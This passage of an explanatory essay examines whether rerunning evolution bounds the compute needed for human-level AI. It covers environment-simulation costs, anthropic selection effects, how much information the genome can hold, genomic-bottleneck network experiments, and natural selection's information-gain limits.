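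Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied to Sempere with a budget. Simulating the neurons in Cotra's calculation takes 10^25 FLOP/s, measured per second of simulated time. Another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would raise the total by 40%, which makes no difference to an estimate this rough. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so the budget works out as follows:

4 × 10^24 ÷ (5 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre

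A 10-by-10-metre square would therefore get 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or about 10^12, comparable to a good graphics card. Kokotajlo thought this was probably enough for a very detailed simulation of physics. A designer could also simulate a smaller planet and use less compute on empty areas.

The same budget looks much tighter when it is divided among animals instead of land. With 10^21 nematodes, each gets about 4,000 FLOP/s, which Kokotajlo rounded up to 10^4. Giving every worm a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would take 10^32 FLOP/s and raise the evolutionary total from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP. He doubted that the worms mattered and preferred to allocate a card to each human-sized creature. Ten billion such creatures could have 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. That is a reasonable way to design a simulation, but it leaves out the animals that supply nearly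 all of the 10^41 FLOP, so it no longer repeats the process whose computation Cotra estimated.

A worm cannot see a landscape, so simulating its environment may not require a graphics card. A few thousand operations a second might be enough to generate what it feels and smells. But the simulation also has to include how its surroundings react, since worms eat bacteria, fungi trap worms, and each changes the conditions for the others. Sempere raised a related difficulty with Kokotajlo's squares: things move between them, and the world has to remain consistent. He also suspected that interactions among many animals would be hard to simulate in parallel, so the computation might take impractically long even on enough hardware.

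Cotra had considered this in her report and thought the learning program would probably account for most of the computation, even in a rich simulated world. Game-playing programs used roughly as much computation as the games they played, and if a program needed other intelligent creatures around it, those could be copies of itself. AlphaGo supports the second point, since much of its improvement came from playing against itself, which gave it harder opponents as it got better. Some readers even suggested that recorded data could replace a simulated world and require almost no computation. But a recording can't respond to what the learner does, so it would have to contain the consequences of every action the learner might try.

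If simulating the environment takes about as much compute as simulating the brains, the total doubles, which is too small a change to require revising a forecast. If it takes 10^10 times as much, the estimate is useless. Neither side had a calculation that ruled out either case.

### Is 10^41 still an upper bound?

Sempere cared about this because he had found the evolution anchor unusually convincing. Many people doubt that neural networks will ever reach human-level intelligence, but it is harder to deny that a full rerun of evolution would probably produce it. If 10^41 FLOP were enough for a full rerun, that figure would be an upper bound on the compute engineers need, whatever one thinks of current methods. It can't serve as that bound if it leaves out the compute needed to simulate the environment.

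After defending his budget, Kokotajlo said that he treated the anchor only as a loose upper limit and that adding six orders of magnitude would barely change his forecasts. Another commenter objected that he had switched from whether the bound was correct to whether it mattered, and added that simulating environments might not get cheaper as quickly as training networks. Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism. He had not realized that some people relied heavily on the anchor, and he agreed that they should allow for the possibility that simulating the environment might add several orders of magnitude.

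Ahuja and Schmidt first tried to find the simplest environment that could produce human-level intelligence. They gave up after about 20 hours, partly because the answer would have undermined the purpose of the anchor. Evolution is a useful reference point because it actually happened, whereas a simplified world is a guess about what would be sufficient, and someone who doubts that AI is feasible can doubt that guess too. They also mention a review by Jennifer Lin, who listed two further requirements for rerunning evolution: simulated bodies to connect brains to the world, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored.

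The 10^41 estimate therefore fails as an upper bound for a literal rerun of evolution, because it includes only one of the things a rerun would need. It can still be a fair guess at what a designer would need, if abstract tests can replace most of the natural environment. Shulman and Bostrom thought they could, and there is a good case for it, but this is a claim about engineering that the history of life does not prove.

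### Luck and the planets where evolution failed

All these calculations assume that one Earth's worth of evolution is enough to produce human-level intelligence. Suppose that evolution produces it on only one in a million planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet will still find that evolution succeeded there, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. If they estimate the computation needed for intelligence from their own planet alone, they leave out the 999,999 planets where evolution failed. Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* makes the same point about the long list of lucky accidents in the Earth's past. Every intelligent species would find such accidents in its own past, and it can't tell from its own existence whether intelligence is common.

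Erdil thought this might make the evolutionary bound worthless. He argued that the proper bound is the compute used on one planet divided by the chance that this much compute produces intelligence. If that chance is one in a million, 10^41 becomes 10^47. The chance could be far smaller, and human existence sets no lower limit on it.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two principles. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as humans or intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, their own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

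They illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and then learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

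Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that people evolved doesn't favour either possibility. SIA, however, multiplies the odds in favour of easy evolution by 10^1000. Evidence that multiplied the odds of hard evolution by a trillion trillion would hardly offset this.

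This strength also makes SIA difficult to accept, since hardly any biological finding could overturn its conclusion. SIA also requires anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves to become certain of it. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, argue that one prominent defence of SIA fails. SIA does not completely remove the problem of luck either. Shulman and Bostrom note that it still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, because a few civilizations running vast numbers of simulated people could account for most observers.

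### What crows and octopuses add

People who reject SIA can still learn from events that their own existence did not require. For example, human observers were bound to find at least one line of animals that became intelligent, but not several.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny, wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and nematodes descend from it too. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom consider such cases good evidence that getting from a worm to this level didn't require astonishing luck, since otherwise it would be unlikely to have happened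 repeatedly on one planet.

This evidence covers only some of the steps to human intelligence, however. All these animals inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and such nervous systems may have evolved only once. That ancestor might have had some inconspicuous feature that made later brains easy to extend. Eyes, similarly, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor. The step from a crow's intelligence to a human's is equally uncertain. An octopus's brain may work in a way that cannot be scaled up, just as a chess program does not develop into a general intelligence. In slides on the same question, Shulman listed the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, the last step from animals such as chimpanzees is hard, or the common ancestor's brain design was lucky. We can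 infer little from the absence of a second species at the human level, because the first to reach it tends to wipe out or pre-empt its rivals.

Timing gives some evidence about that last step. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets that complete every step in time, the steps and the time left over at the end all have about the same average length, however difficult each step is. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to T^n. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, intelligence arrived after 80% of the available time. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished this early, so a much larger number of steps is unlikely.

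A typical hard step should therefore have taken hundreds of millions of years. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six million years ago, which Erdil considered too short a time for a hard step. This is evidence against Shulman's second possibility, but it isn't decisive, because the waiting time starts when a step first becomes possible, and a rare innovation might have been possible in many clever animals long before it occurred in an ape. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes one such case, in which a crude mental module evolves gradually along with the rest of the brain until a far better one replaces it by luck.

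Even if success was rare, the correction may be smaller than the number of failed planets suggests. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that picking the best of N separate computations is much less useful than running one computation N times as long. Erdil combined this with Hanson's model, in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilization that expands into space. The chance of success grows as T^n, where T is the length of the run and n is the number of hard steps, so a single run would have to last about 10^(20/n) times as long to make success likely. That is a factor of 100 for ten hard steps, about 2,000 for six, about 5 million for three, and the full 10^20 for one. Ahuja and Schmidt therefore allow for an increase of up to six orders of magnitude, from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP.

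So if there were only a few hard steps, it is less likely that one of them fell within the last few million years, but the correction for luck is larger if any of them lies in the part of evolution that engineers must repeat. If all the luck was in the origin of life or of complex cells, the estimate needs no correction, because engineers can start with working computers.

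## How much the genome can hold

The results of evolution reach a newborn mainly through DNA, however much computation produced them. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, far too few to record each connection in a human brain. Patel's argument against treating evolution as pretraining depends on this shortfall. The arithmetic is solid, but it limits only the amount of detail people can inherit, and a few inherited instructions can still have a large effect.

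### From base pairs to synapses

Each base pair takes one of four forms, so it holds two bits. The genome's three billion base pairs therefore hold 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the size as 3 gigabytes, which is what the sequence takes up as a text file that uses a full byte (eight bits) for each letter, four times what is needed. The smaller figure slightly strengthens Patel's argument, since he compares the genome with AI models that take up terabytes.

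The brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Storing a single bit for each, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take 10^14 bits:

10^14 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17,000

The genome is therefore about 17,000 times too small, even if every base pair did nothing but describe synapses.

One bit per synapse leaves out where each synapse goes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, also estimated the information needed to specify this. Identifying a connection's target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so 10^14 connections need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimated that the wiring of the cortex alone takes about 260 terabytes, or 350,000 times the genome's capacity. In a Cold Spring Harbor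 Laboratory article about their work, Diamond quotes a ratio of 400,000.

In very small animals, the genome has enough room to specify every connection between neurons. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* holds about 2 × 10^8 bits, while a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs only 302², or about 90,000 bits. The worm's wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

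### The part that builds a brain

Most of the human genome seems to do very little. Geneticists estimate the useful share by looking for positions where mutations do harm, because selection keeps harmful variants rare and slows change at those positions. Earlier comparisons between species suggested that 5–6% of the genome is under this kind of selection, and a later one of 240 placental mammals gave 10.7%. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) looked instead at variation among living people, which can also reveal positions that became important only recently. They estimate that mutations are harmful in 7–9% of the noncoding genome, which is everything except the 1–2% that codes for proteins.

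Taking 10% as a round figure for the whole genome leaves 75 megabytes. This could be too high, because a position that works equally well with either of two letters holds one bit, not two. It could also be too low, because Di and colleagues count a mutation as neutral if it changes reproductive success by less than about 0.001%, and many such tiny effects might add up.

Only part of those 75 megabytes affects the brain. *NeuroSCORE is a genome-wide omics-based model that identifies candidate disease genes* uses a list of 2,442 genes, out of 18,759 (13%), that are unusually active in the brain. If these genes and the DNA that controls them make up 13% of the useful genome, they hold about 10 megabytes. That is a low estimate, because genes active throughout the body also help build neurons.

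| What counts | Size | Synapses per bit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole genome | 750 MB | 17,000 |
| The 10% under selection | 75 MB | 170,000 |
| The share of that 10% for genes especially active in the brain | 10 MB | 1.3 million |

Besides DNA, people inherit the machinery in the egg that reads it, although the genome contains the instructions for most of that machinery. There is also a limit on how fast natural selection could have built up even 10 megabytes of useful instructions.

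### What a short recipe can do

The difference between the brain's capacity and the genome's may not show how much people learn. The forum post *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* compared the training of ChatGPT with human evolution and suggested that a child who hears speech is only fine-tuning inherited knowledge of language. One commenter replied that the genome is too small for this, and that about 99.9% of what people know, meaning the strengths of their synapses, comes from their own experience.

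The post's author found this intuitively convincing but answered that information often takes far less space in condensed form than in the form in which it is used. For example, a short program in a high-level language compiles into a much longer list of machine instructions. The author guessed that 10 megabytes of condensed Python would be more than enough to automate a human, for someone who knew what to write, but later withdrew most of the original post. The objection to the subtraction is still right. Synapses may follow a pattern that a simple rule generates, or differ by chance as the brain grows, and in either case neither genes nor experience has to specify each one.

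A genome of n bits can specify one of 2^n possible brains. This limits the number of possible brains, but not how large or intricate each one is. Zador's example is a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which describes a grid of any size. Another short instruction is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. As in the toy example, nearly all the detail in the resulting network would come from training.

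No rule generates arbitrary facts such as the names of past presidents or the words of English, so a genome would have to store them one by one. People therefore can't inherit most of what a language model stores in its parameters. They might still inherit a tendency to look for objects, causes or other people's intentions, if a short enough set of instructions can produce it. The forum post ends by separating the strength of an inherited prior from its complexity, and the size of the genome limits only the complexity.

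### Wiring that needs no experience

Zador did the same kind of arithmetic as Patel but used it to argue that inheritance matters more than AI researchers had assumed. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for even an excellent learning method to work. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Since the genome can't list the neural connections behind such behaviour, Zador concluded that it must contain rules for making them. He used the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on what the genome can pass on.

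Zador also thought the bottleneck might be useful. A network with many adjustable parameters can overfit, learning accidental details of its training data and then doing badly on new examples. Compact wiring rules leave less room for such details, so they may be more likely to work in new situations. The visual and auditory areas of the cortex, for instance, have similar wiring although they handle different senses. Zador added that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, which suggests that the human genome could have been larger if that had helped. This is weak evidence, because very large genomes consist mostly of repeated sequences and need not contain more useful information.

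In his account, inheritance and learning usually work together. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but each map's content depends on where the animal goes. If two species perform equally well as adults, the one that is competent at birth should outcompete the other, since more of its young survive. Learning is worthwhile when conditions change too quickly for selection to follow, or when the useful facts are local, like the position of a fruit grove.

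Experiments can test how much wiring develops without experience. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, studied how young zebrafish use moving visual patterns to guide their swimming. Fish raised in darkness developed this response normally. The researchers then raised fish in an anaesthetic that stopped their neurons from firing. Once the drug washed out, these fish could swim and responded correctly 75–90% of the time. A working circuit had formed without visual experience or the electrical activity that many neuroscientists thought was necessary.

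A mammal's cortex is much larger and depends more on learning, but some of its organization also appears without input from the senses. *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly* tracked electrical activity in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from mouse stem cells. They formed small-world networks, in which most links are local but a few steps connect any two points. Organoids modelled on the lower part of the forebrain also became more modular than those modelled on the upper part, and this difference was associated with the types of cell they contained. This is evidence for inherited structure, but organoids have no behaviour, so they can't show what the structure is good for.

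### Compressing a network into a small genome

A rule that connects neighbours produces a regular grid, but a spider needs circuits that can build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether compact rules can produce a network that already has a skill. They used two networks. The p-network (for phenotype) performs the task, and a much smaller g-network (for genome) generates the p-network's weights, which set the strength of each connection. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules on the surfaces of real neurons. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons generates the whole p-network.

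Training alternates between the two networks. The p-network practises the task for a while, and the g-network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can. Its imperfect copy becomes the p-network's next starting point. The image experiments repeated this 500 times, which favoured weights that were both good at the task and simple enough to generate. The aim is to minimize

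J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the amount of information in the g-network G, and γ sets how much weight to give to size. In practice, the researchers fixed the size of the g-network and minimized the error.

| Task | Parameters in the p-network | Compression | Performance before any learning | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
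| Recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| The same | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game *BeamRider* | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Almost the trained level | About double the untrained score |
| Making a simulated cheetah run (HalfCheetah) | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | Often runs by tumbling or sliding |

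Guessing would score 10% on either image task. In *BeamRider*, initial performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. Shuffling the generated weights in the digit network reduced its initial score to chance, so the g-networks had captured more than the general range of the weights.

How well these inherited weights transferred to new tasks depended on what they encoded. Weights for recognizing digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognize clothing. Weights from the photograph task transferred much better. A randomly initialized network needed about 20 passes through a set of house-number images to learn to read them, while one that began with all the photograph weights needed only one. Weights generated by the g-network worked just as well, although the g-network had 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the generated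 weights did better than the originals, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, presumably because those layers had specialized in the original categories.

The cheetah gave a similar result. Ordinary training often produced odd gaits, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, whereas the compressed networks learned to run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted faster because they had no odd gaits to unlearn.

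Compression let the network start at a higher level on the original photographs, but it then improved at the same rate as a randomly initialized network that had already reached that level. The networks that Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved started no better than the networks they were compared with, but then learned much faster. An inheritance can therefore provide skill at birth, faster learning, or both, so an animal that walks on its first day is not necessarily a fast learner.

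The house-number result is the most relevant one for human sample efficiency. The g-network had 14,958 parameters, or about 60 kilobytes at 32 bits each, which is less than 1% of the 10 megabytes estimated for the brain. It cut the training needed for a different task about twentyfold. But the network needed fewer passes through the same images, not fewer images, and both tasks involved recognizing small colour pictures. The result shows that a tiny inheritance can save a lot of training, but not that the human genome does this for language or driving.

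The compression ratios also need to be read with care. Ordinary networks are so redundant that standard methods can remove 90% of their weights with little loss, so a ratio of 322 partly reflects how oversized the original network was. That ratio is also about a thousand times smaller than the one needed for the cortex. In principle, the method could go much further, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Labels for 10^10 neurons need about 33 bits, compared with ten in the digit experiment. This shows that a small g-network could generate a cortex-sized network, but it doesn't show that the resulting network would be intelligent.

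The biggest difference from nature is that the g-network learns by copying weights the p-network acquired through experience, as if offspring inherited what a parent had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic and that they used gradient descent in both loops to save time. Their experiments are therefore evidence about what a small genome can contain, but they provide little evidence about whether natural selection could find such a genome.

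Later work has varied the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a probability distribution for each weight, so every individual turns out slightly different. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues applied the idea to networks with memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026). One task was to read a stream of zeros and ones and report whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The network grew by adding a copy of the same module each time the task required remembering one more digit.

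With 80 neurons per module, each new module has 80², or 6,400, connections from the previous one. Training these directly adds one parameter per connection, whereas a small network that generated them needed almost no extra parameters as the task got harder. In networks with smaller modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better. They were highly consistent from one module to the next, while directly trained connections had no similarity. The task suits this approach unusually well, since remembering a 30th digit is much like remembering a 29th, and few problems that animals face are so repetitive.

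### Inherited rules for learning and growth

A genome can also specify how synapses change. A common form of learning rule adjusts the strength of a connection between neurons with activities x and y by

Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

where A, B, C, D and η are constants. A positive A strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. If each connection had its own five constants, the rules would take more space than the weights themselves. If all connections of the same type share them, five numbers can govern billions of synapses. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) looks for compact rules of this kind, and it discusses an earlier method that repeatedly merged similar rules and evolved them again. In this approach, what passes to the next generation is mainly a way of learning, and the weights develop during life.

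The genome might need little extra information to specify the timing of development. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) uses a single compact generator that takes neuron positions and the animal's age among its inputs, so it can produce a different wiring diagram for each stage of growth. Since each stage modifies the one before, the diagrams share much of their structure and don't need separate descriptions. The generator is optimized for several ages at once because a young animal has to function before its brain is complete. Timing could also affect learning by determining which parts of the brain are ready first and what they can learn from.

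### The case for reward functions

Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that reward and loss functions may be the most important part of the inheritance. Engineers usually give a network one mathematically simple loss, such as its error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many, which differ between regions and switch on at different ages. Together they would act as a curriculum that directs a child's learning.

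He relies on a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins with a general design and little knowledge. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and produces rewards.

Any theory like this has to explain how genes can attach rewards to things our ancestors never encountered. Marblestone uses spiders to illustrate a possible mechanism. The Steering Subsystem has simple senses of its own, and it might trigger a flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Part of the amygdala then learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance, using any concept the cortex has learned. Eventually, hearing that there is a spider on your back is enough to trigger the flinch. The genome only has to specify a crude detector, a reaction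 and a predictor that can learn. The same mechanism could connect innate shame to the thought of annoying a famous scientist.

Such a system could be very compact. Patel suggests that a reward function might take one line of Python. At 80 characters a line, a thousand of them would take up 80 kilobytes. Marblestone adds that the cortex needs few instructions for its size because its design repeats, just as code for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than code for a three-layer one. This could help explain how the human brain grew so large with relatively few genetic changes since our split from chimpanzees.

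His main evidence comes from surveys that classify mouse brain cells by the RNA they contain. These surveys have found far more varied and unusual cell types in the Steering Subsystem than in the cortex. Marblestone argues that innate circuits require this variety, because genes can connect two particular neurons without learning only if the cells carry distinctive molecules that let them recognize each other. A region that learns its connections can work with fewer cell types.

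Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and the cell types support only part of it. They suggest that the lower brain has more specialized innate wiring, but that wiring doesn't have to produce rewards. The same regions control breathing, sleep and body temperature, and Marblestone includes innate navigation circuits in the Steering Subsystem. He says that nobody knows how most of these cells connect or what their circuits do.

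Patel pointed out that the innate system would need its own vision, with separate connections for spiders, faces and everything else it reacts to, so it would be more complicated than a few lines of code. Marblestone agreed, and said that this was why he would expect much of the brain's share of the genome to encode it. When Patel asked how much DNA it would take, Marblestone didn't know.

Patel also suggested that AI might need a better way of representing what it sees and hears, rather than better rewards. Marblestone agreed this was possible and mentioned work on vision systems that need less training because their design assumes objects have surfaces and can hide one another. The cortex may have improved too. Patel cited research by Suzana Herculano-Houzel showing that primate brains gain neurons more efficiently than rodent brains as they get heavier, and Marblestone acknowledged that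 changes in the cortex's design might have contributed.

The size of the genome can't settle this disagreement, because wiring rules, learning rules and reward functions are all small enough to fit in it. A count of cell types can't show how much less data a learner needs when it has a good reward function. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical learners on the same experience, one with a simple loss and the other with a set of innate rewards like those Marblestone describes, and compare how much data each needed to learn a new skill.

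## How fast natural selection can add information

The nematodes in Cotra's calculation performed a huge amount of computation, but each could affect later genomes only through its offspring. If a worm is equally likely to breed or to die first, whether it breeds carries at most one bit of information, whatever the worm sensed and did during its life. The number of animals that have lived is therefore a poor guide to how much information the human lineage gained through selection. Population geneticists instead estimate how quickly selection can add information to the genes of one interbreeding population. Their estimates range from a fraction of a bit to tens of thousands of bits per generation.

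### One bit per generation

Suppose that each pair of parents has four offspring and that two of them survive to breed, which keeps the population constant. One allele, or variant of a gene, starts in one animal out of 1,024. Selection is strongest if every carrier survives while half of all offspring die, which doubles the share of carriers to one in 512. After ten such generations, every animal has the allele. Picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection has supplied one bit per generation. More generally, if a fraction f of the offspring survive, no allele can become more than 1/f times as common in one generation, so selection can add at most log₂(1/f) bits per generation.

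Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies the same reasoning to a species in which two of each pair's 16 offspring survive, which gives three bits. Yudkowsky puts mammals at roughly one bit, since many have more than four young but selection is far from perfect. All the genes under selection share this bit. Population size makes no difference, because an allele doubles no faster among a trillion animals than among a thousand.

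The idea of such a limit goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1957 counted the deaths needed to replace one allele with a better one. In the simplest case, let p be the share of the population with the better allele, and let everyone else have an extra chance s of dying. Selection then kills a fraction s(1 − p) of the population each generation, while p rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p, the deaths per unit increase in p. Adding these up from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives

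total deaths = ln(1/p₀) × population size

Since s cancels out, weak selection needs as many deaths as strong selection, spread over more generations. For an allele that starts in one animal out of 10,000, the deaths total 9.2 times the population. Haldane's typical figure was about 30 times, partly because most animals carry two copies of each gene and one copy can hide the effects of the other. If these deaths make up a tenth of each generation, the replacement takes 300 generations. Nunney describes this as Haldane's long-term speed limit for replacing alleles.

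*Fruit of Preterition* points out that ln(1/p₀) is also a quantity of information, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The allele in the example therefore supplies 13.3 bits over 300 generations, or about 0.04 bits per generation.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. He showed that it accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load Lₑ, the fitness a population loses while better alleles replace worse ones. In bits, the rate is Lₑ/ln 2. With his value of 0.199 for Lₑ, the rate is 0.29 bits per generation, or around 10^8 bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, at roughly one generation a year. Kimura derived the load from a hypothesis that evolution adjusts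 mutation rates and the dominance of genes to keep the total load as low as possible; he did not measure it.

Robert Worden's 1995 limit concerned a species' body and behaviour rather than its DNA. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates it as log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per mating pair. Four offspring give one bit and 16 give three, as before. Worden measures information by how much a species' traits have narrowed. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the spread of its body weights shrinks from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5. He argued that the limit also applies to species that reproduce sexually, though he says his mathematics was not rigorous.

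### Whether sex raises the limit

The physicist David MacKay contradicted this in 1999. His model, which Worden describes in order to dispute it, has a genome of G positions, each good or bad. An animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and only the fitter half survives. In a random starting population, animals average G/2 good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the upper half of a bell curve raises its average by 0.8 standard deviations, so the survivors average about 0.4√G more good positions than the population they came from. For a genome of 10^8 positions, that is a gain of 4,000 in one generation.

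Without sex, the survivors' offspring are near-copies and the useful variation soon runs out. Only mutation then adds new variation, and MacKay found a gain of about one bit per generation. Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genomes in their offspring, keeps producing animals that are well above or below average, so selection can keep adding around √G bits per generation. Selection can act on many alleles at once because each death removes thousands of slightly inferior ones.

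Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. The function of a protein depends on how its parts fold together, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme to work. He argues that fitness is at the very least a product of such contributions, so one zero makes the whole product zero. Multiplication alone does little to weaken MacKay's result, because his model selects animals by rank, and they rank in the same order whether each good position adds one point or multiplies fitness by 1.01. The possibility of a zero is a more serious objection, because some changes would then be useless until others are in place.

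Worden's own example depends on each improvement having to wait for the one before. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The right combination would arise by chance in only about one animal in 10^12, so he divides it into ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. A stage begins in one animal out of 16 and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, so all ten take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. He could think of no way for sex to speed up the spread of a fitter type. But if the ten improvements were useful separately, they could spread at the same time and recombination could bring them together in closer to 130 generations than 1,300.

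Geneticists call such dependence between genes epistasis. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) compare two extremes of epistasis in a standard model, where a population starts with a random genome and improves one mutation at a time. With no epistasis, the population always reaches the best possible genome. With maximal epistasis, where changing any position alters the effect of every other, it gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, where L is the length of the genome. A population of bacteria with five million positions in their genome would stop after about 17 improvements, having changed one position in 300,000.

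At that point any single change would be harmful, so every position is under selection. Biologists commonly count two bits for each such position, which would give 10 million bits gained from selection, although nearly all of the sequence is still random. Real genomes lie between the extremes, so the 75 megabytes of human DNA under selection could hold much less information gained from selection than its size suggests.

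### Gaining information in a population ruled partly by chance

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define information by comparing what evolution would produce with and without selection. If selection fixes n positions that would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits. If it makes good alleles somewhat more likely at many positions, each position adds a small amount to the total.

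Part of the conflict with MacKay comes from how information is counted. After the first generation in his model, each position is only very slightly more likely to be good than bad, and by this definition the whole genome has gained less than half a bit. The total then grows roughly with the square of the number of generations, so the genome still fills up after on the order of √G generations.

Their bound on the gain per generation is

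gain ≤ kN⟨C⟩

Here N is the number of individuals in the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies, and ⟨C⟩ is its expected value. C is the average of w log₂ w over the population, where w is an individual's relative fitness, its expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If half the animals breed equally and the rest don't breed at all, w is 2 for one half and 0 for the other, and C is one bit. In the older theories, that one bit would be the limit, but this bound multiplies it by the size of the population.

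The extra factor comes from chance. Even without selection, a new allele in a finite population eventually either disappears or spreads to everyone, so selection only has to change the odds. Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of C. Selection strong enough to spread an allele in a single generation gains only one bit per unit, because it mostly affects how fast the allele spreads, not whether it does. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their calculations, which is why their limits were so much stricter.

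For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10^4 and a small C of 0.03. This gives a bound of 2 × 10^4 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation, enough to fill 10% of the genome in a million generations. They think this much information is unlikely to have accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

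### Keeping what selection has gained

Mutation keeps damaging useful sequences, so some selection is needed just to preserve them. The traditional estimate is that selection can maintain about 1/μ positions, where μ is the mutation rate per position per generation. At roughly the human rate of 10^-8, that is 10^8 positions, or 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky proposed this figure as a ceiling for the human genome. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a computer simulation contradicted that ceiling, though this doesn't mean that the genome holds more.

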